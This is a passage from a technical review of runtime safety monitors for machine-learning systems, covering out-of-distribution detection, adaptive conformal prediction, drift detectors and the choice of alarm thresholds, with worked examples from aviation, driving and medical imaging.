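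Even when both assumptions hold, the method treats most of the data as ordinary, even after the data has changed. In the dirty-lens example, every score rises, the contamination estimate climbs, and the method allows fewer and fewer alarms. With the settings above, it would stop raising alarms altogether after about two months. It would still meet its guarantee, because it would raise no false alarms. A team using this method would need a separate drift detector with a fixed reference.

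Balachandran also proves that some loss of detection is unavoidable without labels. Imagine two situations. In one, ordinary data has drifted so that high scores are more common. In the other, ordinary data is unchanged, but some unusual inputs have arrived whose scores look exactly like the highest 10% of ordinary scores. The monitor receives the same scores in both, so it must set the same threshold. If it keeps false alarms within the target α in the first situation, its detection rate in the second can't exceed

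α / (π + α(1 − π)).

With α = 10%, this limit is 92% for a contamination rate of 1%, 69% for 5% and 53% for 10%. A monitor with labels could catch every unusual input in the second situation. The limit applies to a worst case, and unusual inputs that stand out more are easier to catch. The experiments used stored features rather than a working system, so they don't show how the method would perform on a car or in a hospital.

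### Adaptive conformal prediction

If the system soon learns whether each prediction was right, it can correct itself without guessing. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a simple way to do this for forecasts with a margin of error. Suppose the true value should fall outside the margin in a share α of cases. The method keeps a working target, α*ₜ*, and uses it to set the margin at step *t*. After seeing the true value, it updates the target:

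α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*).

Here err*ₜ* is 1 if the true value fell outside the margin and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a small step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, each error lowers the working target by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next margin. Each success raises the target by 0.05 points. These changes cancel out when one forecast in ten is wrong.

This works for any sequence of data, with no need for exchangeability. If the working target falls below 0, the margin becomes infinite, so the next forecast can't be wrong and the target rises again. A similar argument stops it from rising far above 1. Since the target can't wander far from where it started, errors and successes must balance in the long run. After *T* steps, the share of errors differs from α by at most

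(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (*T*γ),

where α₁ is the starting target. With α₁ = 10% and the same γ, this is 181/*T*, so it takes 18,100 steps to guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the target. A larger γ shortens the wait but makes the margin less stable. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so errors can still cluster in a bad hour.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock prices, where the outcome is known the next day. A fixed target failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to the intended error rate. Some vehicles get feedback sooner. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for simulated cars that uses the method to predict how close the car will come to an obstacle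 within five time steps. The monitor can check its prediction five steps later.

For an OOD monitor, err*ₜ* would be 1 when the monitor flags an ordinary input, so computing it requires knowing which inputs were ordinary. Counting every alarm as an error would remove that requirement, but it would hold the total alarm rate at α regardless of the inputs. The monitor would then accept images taken through the dirty lens, just as the nightly threshold did.

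Late feedback is a problem too. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a version for outcomes that arrive τ steps after the forecast:

α*ₜ*₊τ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*).

This amounts to running τ separate sequences in rotation, each updated only from its own outcomes, so the guarantee takes about τ times as long to reach the same precision. If the hospital model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days makes 100 predictions a day, τ is 1,400, and guaranteeing an error rate within one percentage point of the target would take about 25 million patients. Real error rates usually settle much faster than this worst-case bound, but the guarantee itself is of little use when outcomes arrive slowly.

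How much a delay matters also depends on how long conditions last. A 14-day delay is short if the patient population changes over several years, but a week-long outbreak would be over before the first correction. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. In their simulations, this ratio predicted performance well for one kind of time pattern and less well for two others.

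In many deployments, someone has to review an input to find out whether it was ordinary. When an aircraft breaks off a landing, for example, nothing automatically establishes whether the runway image was ordinary. If unusual inputs are rare, staff would need to review only the alarms, because the monitor can treat all unflagged inputs as ordinary with little error. A hospital could review a few alarms a day, but a camera monitor with 1,800 false alarms an hour would overwhelm its reviewers.

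## Should a monitor look for unfamiliar inputs or for wrong outputs?

A well-calibrated threshold limits alarms on ordinary inputs, but not on unusual inputs that the model handles well. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that these alarms come from choosing the wrong target. They think researchers should judge a monitor by whether it stops wrong outputs, since that is its purpose, and treat unfamiliarity as a rough stand-in for wrongness.

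### Where does "in-distribution" end?

They argue in part that nobody can say exactly which inputs are in-distribution. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and brightened the test images in steps. The network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Any boundary between ordinary and too bright is arbitrary. Rejecting every image at a factor of 2 would mostly discard correct outputs, but accepting them all would let through about three times as many errors as on the original images.

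Human judgement doesn't settle the matter, because the images that people find strange needn't be the ones that confuse a network. Guérin and colleagues propose a different boundary, the model scope, which is the set of inputs on which the model is right. If *f*(*x*) is the model's output and Ω(*x*) the correct answer, the scope is

*D* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}.

A perfect out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor would raise an alarm on every input outside *D* and on no others. Anyone with labelled data can check whether an input belongs to *D*, although a task like finding a runway also needs a limit on acceptable error. *D* depends on the model, so it changes whenever engineers retrain.

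A network's scope is the set of inputs it handles correctly. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor is designed to reject unfamiliar inputs, even when they are within that scope. If it rejects a brightened image of a cat that the network still recognises, it discards a correct output. Even when it works as intended, it also lets through the network's errors on familiar inputs.

### A perfect OOD detector still misses errors

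Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector to find out how much this matters. They used three sets of small images as ordinary data and paired each with nine unusual sets: three with new kinds of object, three with altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and three with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to fool a network. They tested two networks on each of the resulting 27 OOD data sets. Because they knew where each image came from, they could make the simulated detector reject every unusual image and accept every ordinary one.

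In tests with new kinds of object, the detector never rejected a correct output, because a network trained to recognize only ten kinds of object can't correctly classify an eleventh. But it caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors, because it accepted all the errors on ordinary images. In tests with altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

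If a test set combines the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the same images at a brightness factor of 3, the accuracies above mean that the network gets 630 of the originals and 4,480 of the bright images wrong. A perfect OOD detector rejects all the bright images, so it catches 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%, but also discards 5,520 correct outputs.

Half the images in this mix are unusual, which makes the detector look better than it would if they were rare. If only 100 bright images were mixed with the 10,000 ordinary ones, they would account for about 45 of the 675 errors, so a perfect OOD detector would catch only 7% of them. When unusual inputs are rare and the model is imperfect, most errors occur on ordinary data.

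The choice of target also changed which real monitors looked best. Guérin and colleagues compared six, including Outside-the-Box, which checks feature ranges much as the runway OMS monitor does. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of model errors, but this advantage didn't show when they scored the monitors on detecting unusual images. Leaving out training images that the network got wrong raised Outside-the-Box's average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and left its precision at 68%.

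These results come from small image benchmarks, so the percentages wouldn't apply to a car or an aircraft. But the two mismatches don't depend on the benchmark, and both appeared in the runway experiment.

### Aiming at errors is harder than it sounds

A monitor designed to find errors isn't necessarily better at finding them. Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues describe one such monitor in *SENA*. For each class, it stores the internal features of training images that the network classified correctly and of those it missed. It sets a distance threshold in the region where the two groups overlap, and raises an alarm if a new image's average distance from the correct examples exceeds that threshold.

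In 16 tests with new kinds of object, scored on detecting model errors, SENA and Outside-the-Box each came first in eight. When objects are new, the unfamiliar inputs and the wrong outputs are nearly the same cases, so this comparison has little chance of showing an advantage for SENA. A good network also makes few mistakes on its training data, which leaves a monitor few errors to learn from. The CIFAR-10 network used by Guérin and colleagues got only 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong.

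For a classifier that answers yes or no, building a perfect error monitor is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because reversing every flagged answer would correct all the classifier's mistakes. Model scope gives engineers a clear way to score a monitor, but not a method for building one.

Many monitors called OOD detectors don't directly measure unfamiliarity either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that monitors based on a model's uncertainty confuse being uncertain with being out-of-distribution. A network may be unsure about an ordinary but ambiguous photograph and quite sure about a bizarre one. Monitors based on internal features similarly confuse being far from the training data in feature space with being out-of-distribution. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and training on sample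 outliers don't remove the problem, and that monitors that model the input distribution directly also have fundamental limits.

### Unfamiliar but safe

In a control system, even a wrong output may do no harm if later ones correct it. Lin and colleagues demonstrate this with the cart-pole task, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. They trained a small neural network on one simulated cart, then varied the gravity and the pole's length and mass, running 100 simulations for each setting.

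They counted the system as safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps. The safety margin is the smallest value over those steps of

min(12 − |angle|, 2.4 − |position|),

which is positive only if the system stays within both limits. They also estimated how likely each run would have been under the training conditions. For many settings, the likelihood dropped sharply while the safety margin stayed high. The controller coped well with different pole masses but did worse with stronger gravity and with some pole lengths. An OOD monitor on this cart would have raised alarms in both cases, although only the second kind of change caused trouble.

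Lin and colleagues therefore designed their car monitor to predict safety violations directly. It subtracts an error margin from the predicted distance to an obstacle and raises an alarm if the result is below the minimum safe distance. Adaptive conformal prediction keeps the margin up to date. The system also saves episodes in which its predictions were badly wrong and later trains an extra predictor on them.

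They tested it on a small car driving through corridors, whose controller used 21 laser range readings, and on a race car trained with one other vehicle on the track. Each cell of the table lists the share of violations predicted, followed by alarm precision.

| Unfamiliar conditions | Prediction alone | With adaptive margin | With margin and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, five readings missing | 48%, 100% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
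| Small car, noisy readings | 79%, 97% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Race car, up to five other vehicles | 82%, 71% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

The full method predicted nearly all violations, on average almost five steps ahead, which is close to the maximum possible. But between a fifth and two-fifths of its alarms were false. False alarms also occurred in familiar conditions, where the small car's monitor had a precision of only 56% with the adaptive margin. Collisions were probably far more common in these simulations than on real roads, so precision would be lower on real roads.

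The monitor also knew the exact positions of the car and the obstacles, which a real one might not, so the missing laser readings affected only the controller. If a car used the same damaged sensor for control and monitoring, the predicted distances could be wrong too. The retraining also needed recordings from the new conditions. When readings were missing, it gave extra weight to runs that ended in a crash, which would be expensive to collect outside simulation.

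### Drift alarms that wait for harm

The same choice of target arises for batches of data. Nguyen and colleagues, who hold that a drift alarm is due only when performance falls, developed a drift detector called D3M that needs no correct answers. It relies on the fact that many slightly different models can fit the same training data. If they agree about new inputs, the training data probably settles the answer. If they disagree, the deployed model is more likely to be wrong. The method has three stages:

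1. Train a classifier whose last layer gives a probability distribution over outputs, so that it can supply many alternative sets of predictions.
2. Draw a batch of held-out ordinary inputs and find the alternative that differs most from the classifier's main predictions. Record the share of inputs on which they differ, and repeat for many batches.
3. In use, calculate the same share for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it reaches a high percentile of the recorded values, such as the 90th.

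Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes known to reduce accuracy, with a false alarm rate of at most 10%. The table shows how often D3M detected them.

| Change | 10 inputs per batch | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| New photographs resembling CIFAR-10 | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Lymph-node images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

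The best evidence for D3M comes from the photographs. People collected them to match the original benchmark, so the change is hard to detect from the inputs, yet networks do worse on them. With batches of 50, four tests that look for a difference in distribution raised alarms only 4% or 5% of the time, less than the 10% allowed for chance alarms. But on the heart data, a test of that kind detected the change 98% of the time, compared with 69% for D3M. D3M's results there also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

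The researchers also used hospital records to test the monitors on harmless change. A model trained on patients from before 2018 predicted deaths about as well in later years, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods. When the researchers instead trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell clearly and every method detected the change. D3M's advantage in this hospital was therefore that it raised fewer false alarms.

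D3M can still miss harm completely. Its theory assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. If a new treatment saved patients who would once have died, admission records might look the same as before while the model's predictions became too pessimistic, and nothing would make the alternative models disagree. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that if the alternative models disagree at least as much on ordinary data as on the new data, an idealised version of the method is little more likely to detect the harm than to raise a false alarm, however large the batch. A more accurate model makes this failure less likely.

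### Detectable, relevant or harmful

A change in the inputs may be detectable without affecting the model's outputs, and it may affect the outputs without making them worse. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, distinguished these cases in two public networks that detect diseases in chest X-rays. They altered 2,000 images in ten ways, such as blurring or rotating them, at three levels of severity. One drift detector compared the networks' internal features with those for reference images, and another compared the outputs for five diseases. Each test used 200 altered images and 200 reference images.

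The feature detector raised alarms in 97% of cases and the output detector in 52%. On unaltered images, both raised alarms in only one or two of 30 tests per network, so the gap doesn't come from a badly set threshold.

Badea and colleagues then made a change that could not possibly matter. The last step in each network computes the outputs *z* from 1,024 features *h* by the formula *z* = *Wh* + *b*, where *W* is a fixed matrix and *b* a fixed vector. If a change δ satisfies *W*δ = 0, then

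*W*(*h* + δ) + *b* = *Wh* + *b*,

and every output stays the same. In a network that simply added two features together, for example, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 would have this effect. The researchers made six such changes, three sizes for each network. The feature detector raised an alarm every time and the output detector never did. The feature detector was right that something had changed, but no diagnosis had.

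Ordinary image changes also shift the features partly in directions that have no effect on the five outputs. In a typical case, these directions accounted for about 87% of the change in the features, measured by squared length. This helps explain how a feature detector can be so sensitive and yet be a poor indicator of harm.

Whether output detectors are better can depend on how harm is measured. The researchers also tried to predict how much each image change would harm a network, using signals learned from other kinds of change and from the other network. For the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, the best signal was the average shift in predicted probabilities. Its typical error was 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always guessing the average harm, and the feature signals did no better than guessing the average. But for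 the loss of AUROC, the probability signal's error was 63% larger than the error from guessing the average, while the best feature signal's error was 43% smaller. One reason is that raising all the probabilities together can worsen the Brier score without changing the ranking that AUROC depends on.

A follow-up with two other networks reproduced the main result and also found the opposite failure. When the researchers deliberately shifted the outputs, the feature detector missed all four of the larger shifts, which worsened the Brier score, while the output detector detected all four.

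The image changes were artificial, and both original networks were less accurate than the researchers had required in advance. The evidence from the six harmless changes is still convincing, because the algebra holds however accurate the network is. Badea and colleagues recommend that staff respond to an alarm based on features alone by checking the scanner and the image processing. Withdrawing the model would need further evidence, from its outputs or from correct diagnoses that arrive later.

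### The case for watching inputs

The strongest reason to keep OOD monitors is that engineers cannot label errors from conditions they did not foresee. They can tune an error monitor on clear-weather images until it recognises the runways that the network tends to miss, but those images contain no errors caused by volcanic ash or a cracked lens. When an input is unfamiliar, the system's test results may not apply to it. If an OOD monitor raises an alarm in thin fog and the network still finds the runway, the alarm was unnecessary, but there was no evidence at the time that the network would succeed.

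Error monitors also tend to depend on the network that may be failing. SENA and Outside-the-Box both use its internal features, so whatever corrupts those features may also corrupt the warning. This may be why the OMS monitor that Dario and colleagues tested missed most errors under severe noise.

Alarms about inputs can also help engineers repair the system. A run of alarms for low brightness, for example, suggests a dirty lens or missing training data. Such alarms could be useful even when the monitor didn't need to reject the input in flight. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, proposes using OOD detection to trigger retraining and an update of the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

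European aviation guidance names a model's inputs, its outputs and its internal picture of the situation as things to monitor, according to Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They propose monitoring the internal picture, because an image can meet all the operating conditions and produce a confident output even though the network has failed to pick out the runway's edges and markings. Their monitor uses 34 of 512 learned visual elements, checking which are active, and reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial test set. Confusingly, they also call this "out-of-model-scope" detection, although it tests whether the network has found the evidence it needs, not whether its answer is wrong.

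### Choosing a target

If engineers have labelled data from the conditions a system should handle, they should judge every monitor by how many errors it catches and how many correct outputs it rejects, even if it was designed to look for unfamiliar inputs. Without labels, nobody would have known that the runway OOD monitor did little better than random rejection on clean images. If a monitor can't beat random rejection in those conditions, its alarms there reject correct outputs for almost no benefit.

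A monitor should preferably look for unfamiliar inputs when the concern is broken sensors, new kinds of object or conditions that the tests never covered. In those cases the model is often wrong, or its accuracy is unknown. This approach also suits systems where responding to an alarm takes little extra work, such as sending an X-ray to a radiologist who would have read it anyway. If an aircraft must break off its landing after each alarm, the alarms should be based on better evidence that the output is wrong.

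If engineers can specify a safety limit and measure it independently of the model, predicting violations of that limit is more direct than looking for unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs. Distance to an obstacle may be measurable in this way when a car has a second sensor. A missed tumour is not, because detecting one requires knowing the diagnosis.

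## How should the alarm threshold be chosen?

After deciding what a monitor should detect, engineers must choose the score at which it raises an alarm. They can set a limit on false alarms and catch as many hazards as possible within it, or they can weight false alarms and missed hazards by severity and minimise the expected weighted total.

### A budget or a price

In the Neyman–Pearson approach, engineers set a maximum false alarm rate, then choose the settings with the highest detection rate that stay within it. The best way to do this is to flag inputs in order of their likelihood ratio, starting with the highest, until the false alarm rate reaches the limit. The likelihood ratio is how common that kind of input is among hazards divided by how common it is among ordinary inputs. Suppose a runway camera takes four kinds of image, with these invented shares.

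| Kind of image | Share of ordinary images | Share of hazardous images | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very dark | 0.2% | 50% | 250 |
| Hazy | 0.8% | 30% | 37.5 |
| Dim | 14% | 15% | 1.07 |
| Clear | 85% | 5% | 0.06 |

With a budget of 1%, the monitor should flag the very dark and hazy images, which gives a detection rate of 80%. With a budget of 15%, it can also flag the dim ones, which raises the detection rate to 95%.

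The other rule minimises expected cost. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *C* the cost of a false alarm. As in the formula for precision, *p* is the share of inputs that are hazardous (the hazard rate), *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate. The average cost per input is

*Mp*(1 − *D*) + *C*(1 − *p*)*F*.

This formula assigns no loss to correct alarms, whereas the earlier comparison of *H* and *C* assigned a loss of *C* to every alarm. The two agree if *M* equals *H* − *C*.

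Flagging one more kind of image saves *Mp* times its share of the hazards and adds *C*(1 − *p*) times its share of the ordinary images. It is therefore worth flagging if its likelihood ratio is above

*C*(1 − *p*) / (*Mp*).

*Removable Defects* (2026), which credits the rule to Chow (1957, 1970), concludes that the threshold is "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". If the stakes rise, the threshold has to fall, so engineers should make it adjustable.

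Both rules flag images in the same order and differ only in where they set the threshold, so any budget implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if a team chose the budget only because it sounded small. In the example, a 1% budget is right at a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 only if a miss is between about 27 and 930 times as bad as a false alarm. At 1 in 100,000, the range is about 2,700 to 93,000.

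A false-alarm budget can be applied without knowing the hazard rate. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prefer a limit on rejected ordinary data because the share of unusual inputs is unknown and often changes.

They also extend the rule to models that make mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let *r*(*x*) be the model's expected error on an ordinary input that looks like *x*, and *g*(*x*) the likelihood ratio. They prove that the best score is

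*r*(*x*) + *w* *g*(*x*),

where the weight *w* depends on how bad it is to accept an unusual input. With *w* = 0.9, an ambiguous but familiar image with *r* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.1 scores 0.49, and a strange image with *r* = 0.05 and *g* = 1 scores 0.95. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a similar rule from costs, but its weights depend on the share of ordinary data. Either way, the best monitor combines unfamiliarity with likely error, so engineers needn't choose only one of them.

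### When a monitor is worse than none

Suppose a miss does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms. Monitor A flags very dark, hazy and dim images, so it detects 95% of hazards with a false alarm rate of 15%. Monitor B flags only the very dark and hazy ones, so it detects 80% with a false alarm rate of 1%. The table shows the average harm per input, measured in false alarms.

| Hazard rate | Monitor A | Monitor B | No monitor |
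|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.65 | 2.01 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.210 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.155 | 0.030 | 0.100 |

At a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000, monitor A's expected loss is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.05 from misses and 0.999 × 0.15 ≈ 0.15 from false alarms. At 1 in 10,000, the loss from misses falls to 0.005, but the loss from false alarms stays at about 0.15. Using monitor A is then worse than using no monitor (a total expected loss of about 0.155 versus 0.1), even though monitor A catches 95% of hazards and a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm.

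A is best when hazards are more common than about 1 in 1,070. B is better than both A and no monitor when hazards are rarer than that but more common than 1 in 80,000. A team that limits the false alarm rate to 5% would choose B in every row, which is a mistake in the top row and nearly harmless in the middle one.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied the cost rule to the simulated robot arms described earlier. For each of eight combinations of monitor and fallback, they chose the threshold with the lowest total penalty on validation data. Five of the eight thresholds then produced no alarms on new attempts, which is equivalent to having no monitor. Only one combination had a lower estimated penalty than never intervening. The difference was 0.006 resets per completed task, and its confidence interval included zero.

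A simple timer that stopped any attempt still running at step 168 added a penalty of 0.004 resets per task, compared with 0.084 for the lack-of-movement monitor at its usual setting. Like random rejection, a timer is a useful baseline for judging a monitor.

### Rough estimates of hazards and costs

Engineers rarely know the hazard rate or the cost of a miss precisely, but they don't need to know them separately. The choice depends only on

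*Mp* / (*C*(1 − *p*)),

so doubling the cost of a miss has almost the same effect as doubling the hazard rate. Monitor A is better than B when this quantity is above 0.93.

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and the hazard rate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, B is the safer choice. Choosing B when A would have been better does at most as much harm as 0.010 extra false alarms per input, while choosing A when B would have been better can do as much harm as 0.125. But if the rate could be as high as 1 in 100, wrongly choosing B could do as much harm as 1.36 extra false alarms per input.

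With a fixed threshold, the expected cost is the cost at the average hazard rate, because the formula is linear in *p*. If the three rates in the table are equally likely, the average is about 1 in 270, and the expected cost is 0.33 for A and 0.75 for B. At the middle estimate of 1 in 1,000, the two costs would be nearly equal. The worst case pulls the average far above the middle estimate, so the team should focus on finding out whether that case is realistic.

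A short record without incidents can't show whether A or B is better. If 1,000 independent inputs contained no hazard, the hazard rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, and at that rate A's expected loss would be half of B's. It would take about 3,200 independent inputs without a hazard to rule out every rate at which A is better.

If operators can adjust the threshold later, engineers should compare monitors at the best threshold for each plausible condition. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) does this for algorithms that select cases for a limited staff. Its "operational AUC" averages performance over the likely range of staff capacity instead of over all thresholds, so an algorithm with a lower AUROC can score higher. The method requires estimating several unknown numbers instead of one, because it depends on how capacity varies and how people respond to the algorithm.

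### An experiment on tuning data

To calculate a detection rate, engineers need examples of what the monitor should catch. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, examined how much the choice of examples matters. They built 24 monitors by combining three sets of small images, two networks for each set and four kinds of monitor. They tested each monitor against nine threats, one at a time. The threats were new kinds of object, altered images and adversarial attacks, the same three types that Guérin and colleagues used to simulate a perfect detector.

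The monitor's task was to reject the network's wrong outputs and accept its correct ones. In each run, the researchers tuned the threshold on one of four sets of data: ordinary images alone, ordinary images plus the actual threat, ordinary images plus the eight other threats, or ordinary images plus all nine threats. They then tested the monitor on new ordinary images and new examples of the actual threat. There were 24 × 9 × 4 = 864 runs.

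The threshold was first set to the value with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. In 116 of the 864 runs, the resulting monitor rejected every test image.

Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 score can produce a monitor that rejects every output if the tuning set contains mostly errors. Suppose the network is wrong on 800 of 1,000 tuning images. A monitor that catches 640 of the errors and rejects 20 of the 200 correct outputs has a precision of 97%, a detection rate of 80% and an F1 score of 0.877. Rejecting everything gives a precision of 80%, a detection rate of 100% and a higher F1 score of 0.889.

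Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was duplicating examples until errors made up 40% to 60% of the tuning set. The second was maximising the g-mean, √(*D*(1 − *F*)), where *F* here is the share of correct outputs rejected, so rejecting everything gives a g-mean of zero. Tuning for F1 on balanced data generally caught more errors, while tuning for the g-mean rejected fewer correct outputs.

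Neither the F1 score nor the g-mean includes the real hazard rate or the cost of a miss. Monitor A from the cost example has a g-mean of 0.90 and monitor B 0.89, so A scores higher however rare hazards are, but at a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 it costs five times as much as B. For the same reason, the researchers' finding that their tuned thresholds beat the common practice of accepting 95% of correct outputs needs caution. The tuned thresholds had better F1 scores and g-means on tests full of threats, but lower precision. When hazards are rare, even rejecting 5% of correct outputs may be too many.

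### Why generic threats didn't help

Tuning on the actual threat worked best. Adding the eight other threats made the results worse, because their many examples diluted those of the actual threat. The results were then about the same as tuning on only ordinary images and the other eight threats.

Without the actual threat, using generic threats to set the threshold helped with F1 but hurt with the g-mean. Between the better versions of each approach, ordinary data alone gave better g-means, and F1 did not differ significantly. A team that doesn't know what threat it will face therefore gains nothing from collecting generic ones to set the threshold. Using ordinary data alone still requires labels, because the researchers used the network's mistakes on ordinary images as the errors to catch.

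Their detailed example explains why. It uses a Mahalanobis monitor against an adversarial attack that barely changes the images.

| Tuning data | Errors caught (g-mean) | Correct outputs rejected (g-mean) | Errors caught (F1) | Correct outputs rejected (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 91% | 32% | 97% | 45% |
| Ordinary and actual threat | 88% | 29% | 91% | 32% |
| Ordinary and other threats | 61% | 16% | 94% | 35% |

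The other threats vary widely. Some images look strange but the network still classifies them correctly, so correct outputs can have very high scores. Choosing the threshold by g-mean then gives a high value that accepts these images, and the monitor misses 39% of the errors. Other images look almost normal but the network misclassifies them, so errors can have very low scores. Choosing by F1 gives a low threshold that catches these errors, but neither threshold suits the attack that actually occurs.

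The row with 61% may be the better choice when hazards are rare, because it rejects half as many correct outputs as the others. Dang and colleagues picked this example for its large differences, and their statistical tests measure how consistently one approach beat another, not by how much.

*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) supports the result for a detector's other settings. Performance varied greatly with the OOD data set researchers happened to choose for tuning. A method that used only the network's training data did consistently better than baseline methods for detectors with many settings, and about as well for those with few.

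### Threats nobody foresaw

Franc and colleagues prove that no method can reliably find the best monitor for every possible threat from ordinary data alone, however much of it there is. For example, suppose ordinary images vary in brightness with a standard deviation of 1, and the false alarm budget is 5%. If a fault shifts brightness up by 3, a monitor that flags images brighter than 95% of ordinary ones detects 91% of faulty images. If the fault shifts brightness down by 3, the same monitor detects almost none. Splitting the budget into 2.5% at each end detects 85% in both cases. This is a sensible compromise, but it is not the best monitor for either fault, and ordinary images can't be used to predict which fault will occur.

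Bomatter and colleagues point out that engineers can use ordinary data to set the false alarm rate. For unforeseen threats, the most defensible threshold is therefore one that meets a false alarm budget on held-out ordinary data, and known threats are more useful for testing the finished monitor than for tuning it. If a safety analysis has identified a particular threat, engineers should include it in the tuning data and leave out unrelated ones.

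The threshold should be chosen using data held out from training, because a threshold set on training data alone can produce many false alarms. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) set the thresholds of three monitors with training data alone. In tests with new kinds of object, the monitors flagged 50% to 100% of ordinary images. One monitor detected every unfamiliar Belgian traffic sign, but it also flagged 99% of the German signs it should have accepted.

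Engineers can also learn from threats after they arrive. Franc and colleagues record unlabelled inputs from actual use and train a classifier to tell them from the ordinary data, which gives an estimate of the likelihood ratio. *ASAT* (2025) instead uses human labels for some inputs to update both the score and the threshold. It limits the share of unusual inputs that the monitor accepts, which the paper calls the false positive rate. This limits misses, but the false alarm rate can end up high. Neither method protects a system the first time it meets a new threat.

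### Tuning to a stated objective

Monitizer, a toolkit by Azeem and colleagues, automates the search for good monitor settings. The user supplies a network, ordinary data and an objective, such as detecting as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of ordinary ones. The software tries different settings for each monitor, using random search, grid search or gradient descent. It scores each setting on validation images of the chosen kind, keeps the best, and reports how well the tuned monitor detects many other kinds of unusual image.

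In one test, the network read handwritten digits and the objective was to detect photographs of objects while accepting at least 70% of digits.

| Monitor | False alarm rate | Photographs detected | Noisy digits detected | Inverted digits detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 28.9% | 99% | 28.6% | 100% |
| Energy | 3.3% | 17% | 7.8% | 0% |
| ODIN | 16.9% | 2% | 19.1% | 0% |
| Outside-the-Box | 9% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% |

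The Gaussian monitor met its objective almost perfectly, but it flagged noisy digits no more often than ordinary ones, so it did no better on them than random rejection.

The comparison is also unequal because the random search left the Energy monitor with a false alarm rate of 3.3%, far below the 30% allowed. A better search might have found settings that detected more photographs.

A monitor can meet the objective and still be worse than no monitor. If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and 1 input in 10,000 is a photograph, the expected harm per input is equivalent to 0.290 false alarms with the Gaussian monitor, 0.116 with the Energy monitor, and 0.100 with no monitor. The 70% limit was only an example, and it was much too loose for this hazard rate. Monitizer can also weigh several kinds of unusual input against one another, but the user has to decide how much each one matters.

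### Trading errors through the labels

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, trained a network to recognise conditions in which another network becomes unreliable. In their method, the trade-off between misses and false alarms depends on how engineers label the training data. They applied it to a classifier of speed-limit signs that was 98% accurate on clean images:

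1. Add haze and blur at five levels each to 4,110 images, which gives 25 versions of the data set.
2. Measure the classifier's accuracy on each version.
3. Label every image in a version "normal" if the accuracy is at least 70%, "reduced speed" if it is between 40% and 70%, and "stop" if it is lower. This gave 15, 7 and 3 versions.
4. Train the monitor to predict the label from a single image.

The monitor chose the right label for 92% of test images, while always answering "normal" would have been right for 60%. The 92% is probably optimistic, because the researchers shuffled the images before splitting them, so the same sign could appear in both training and test data with different amounts of haze. The false alarm rate also can't be determined from the accuracy alone. It could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the mistakes were on "normal" images, to about 13%, if all of them were.

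Raising the 70% limit would make the car slow down in more conditions, which would reduce misses but increase false warnings. Vardal and colleagues did not measure this effect, but they warn that too many false warnings could lead people to ignore the monitor or turn it off.

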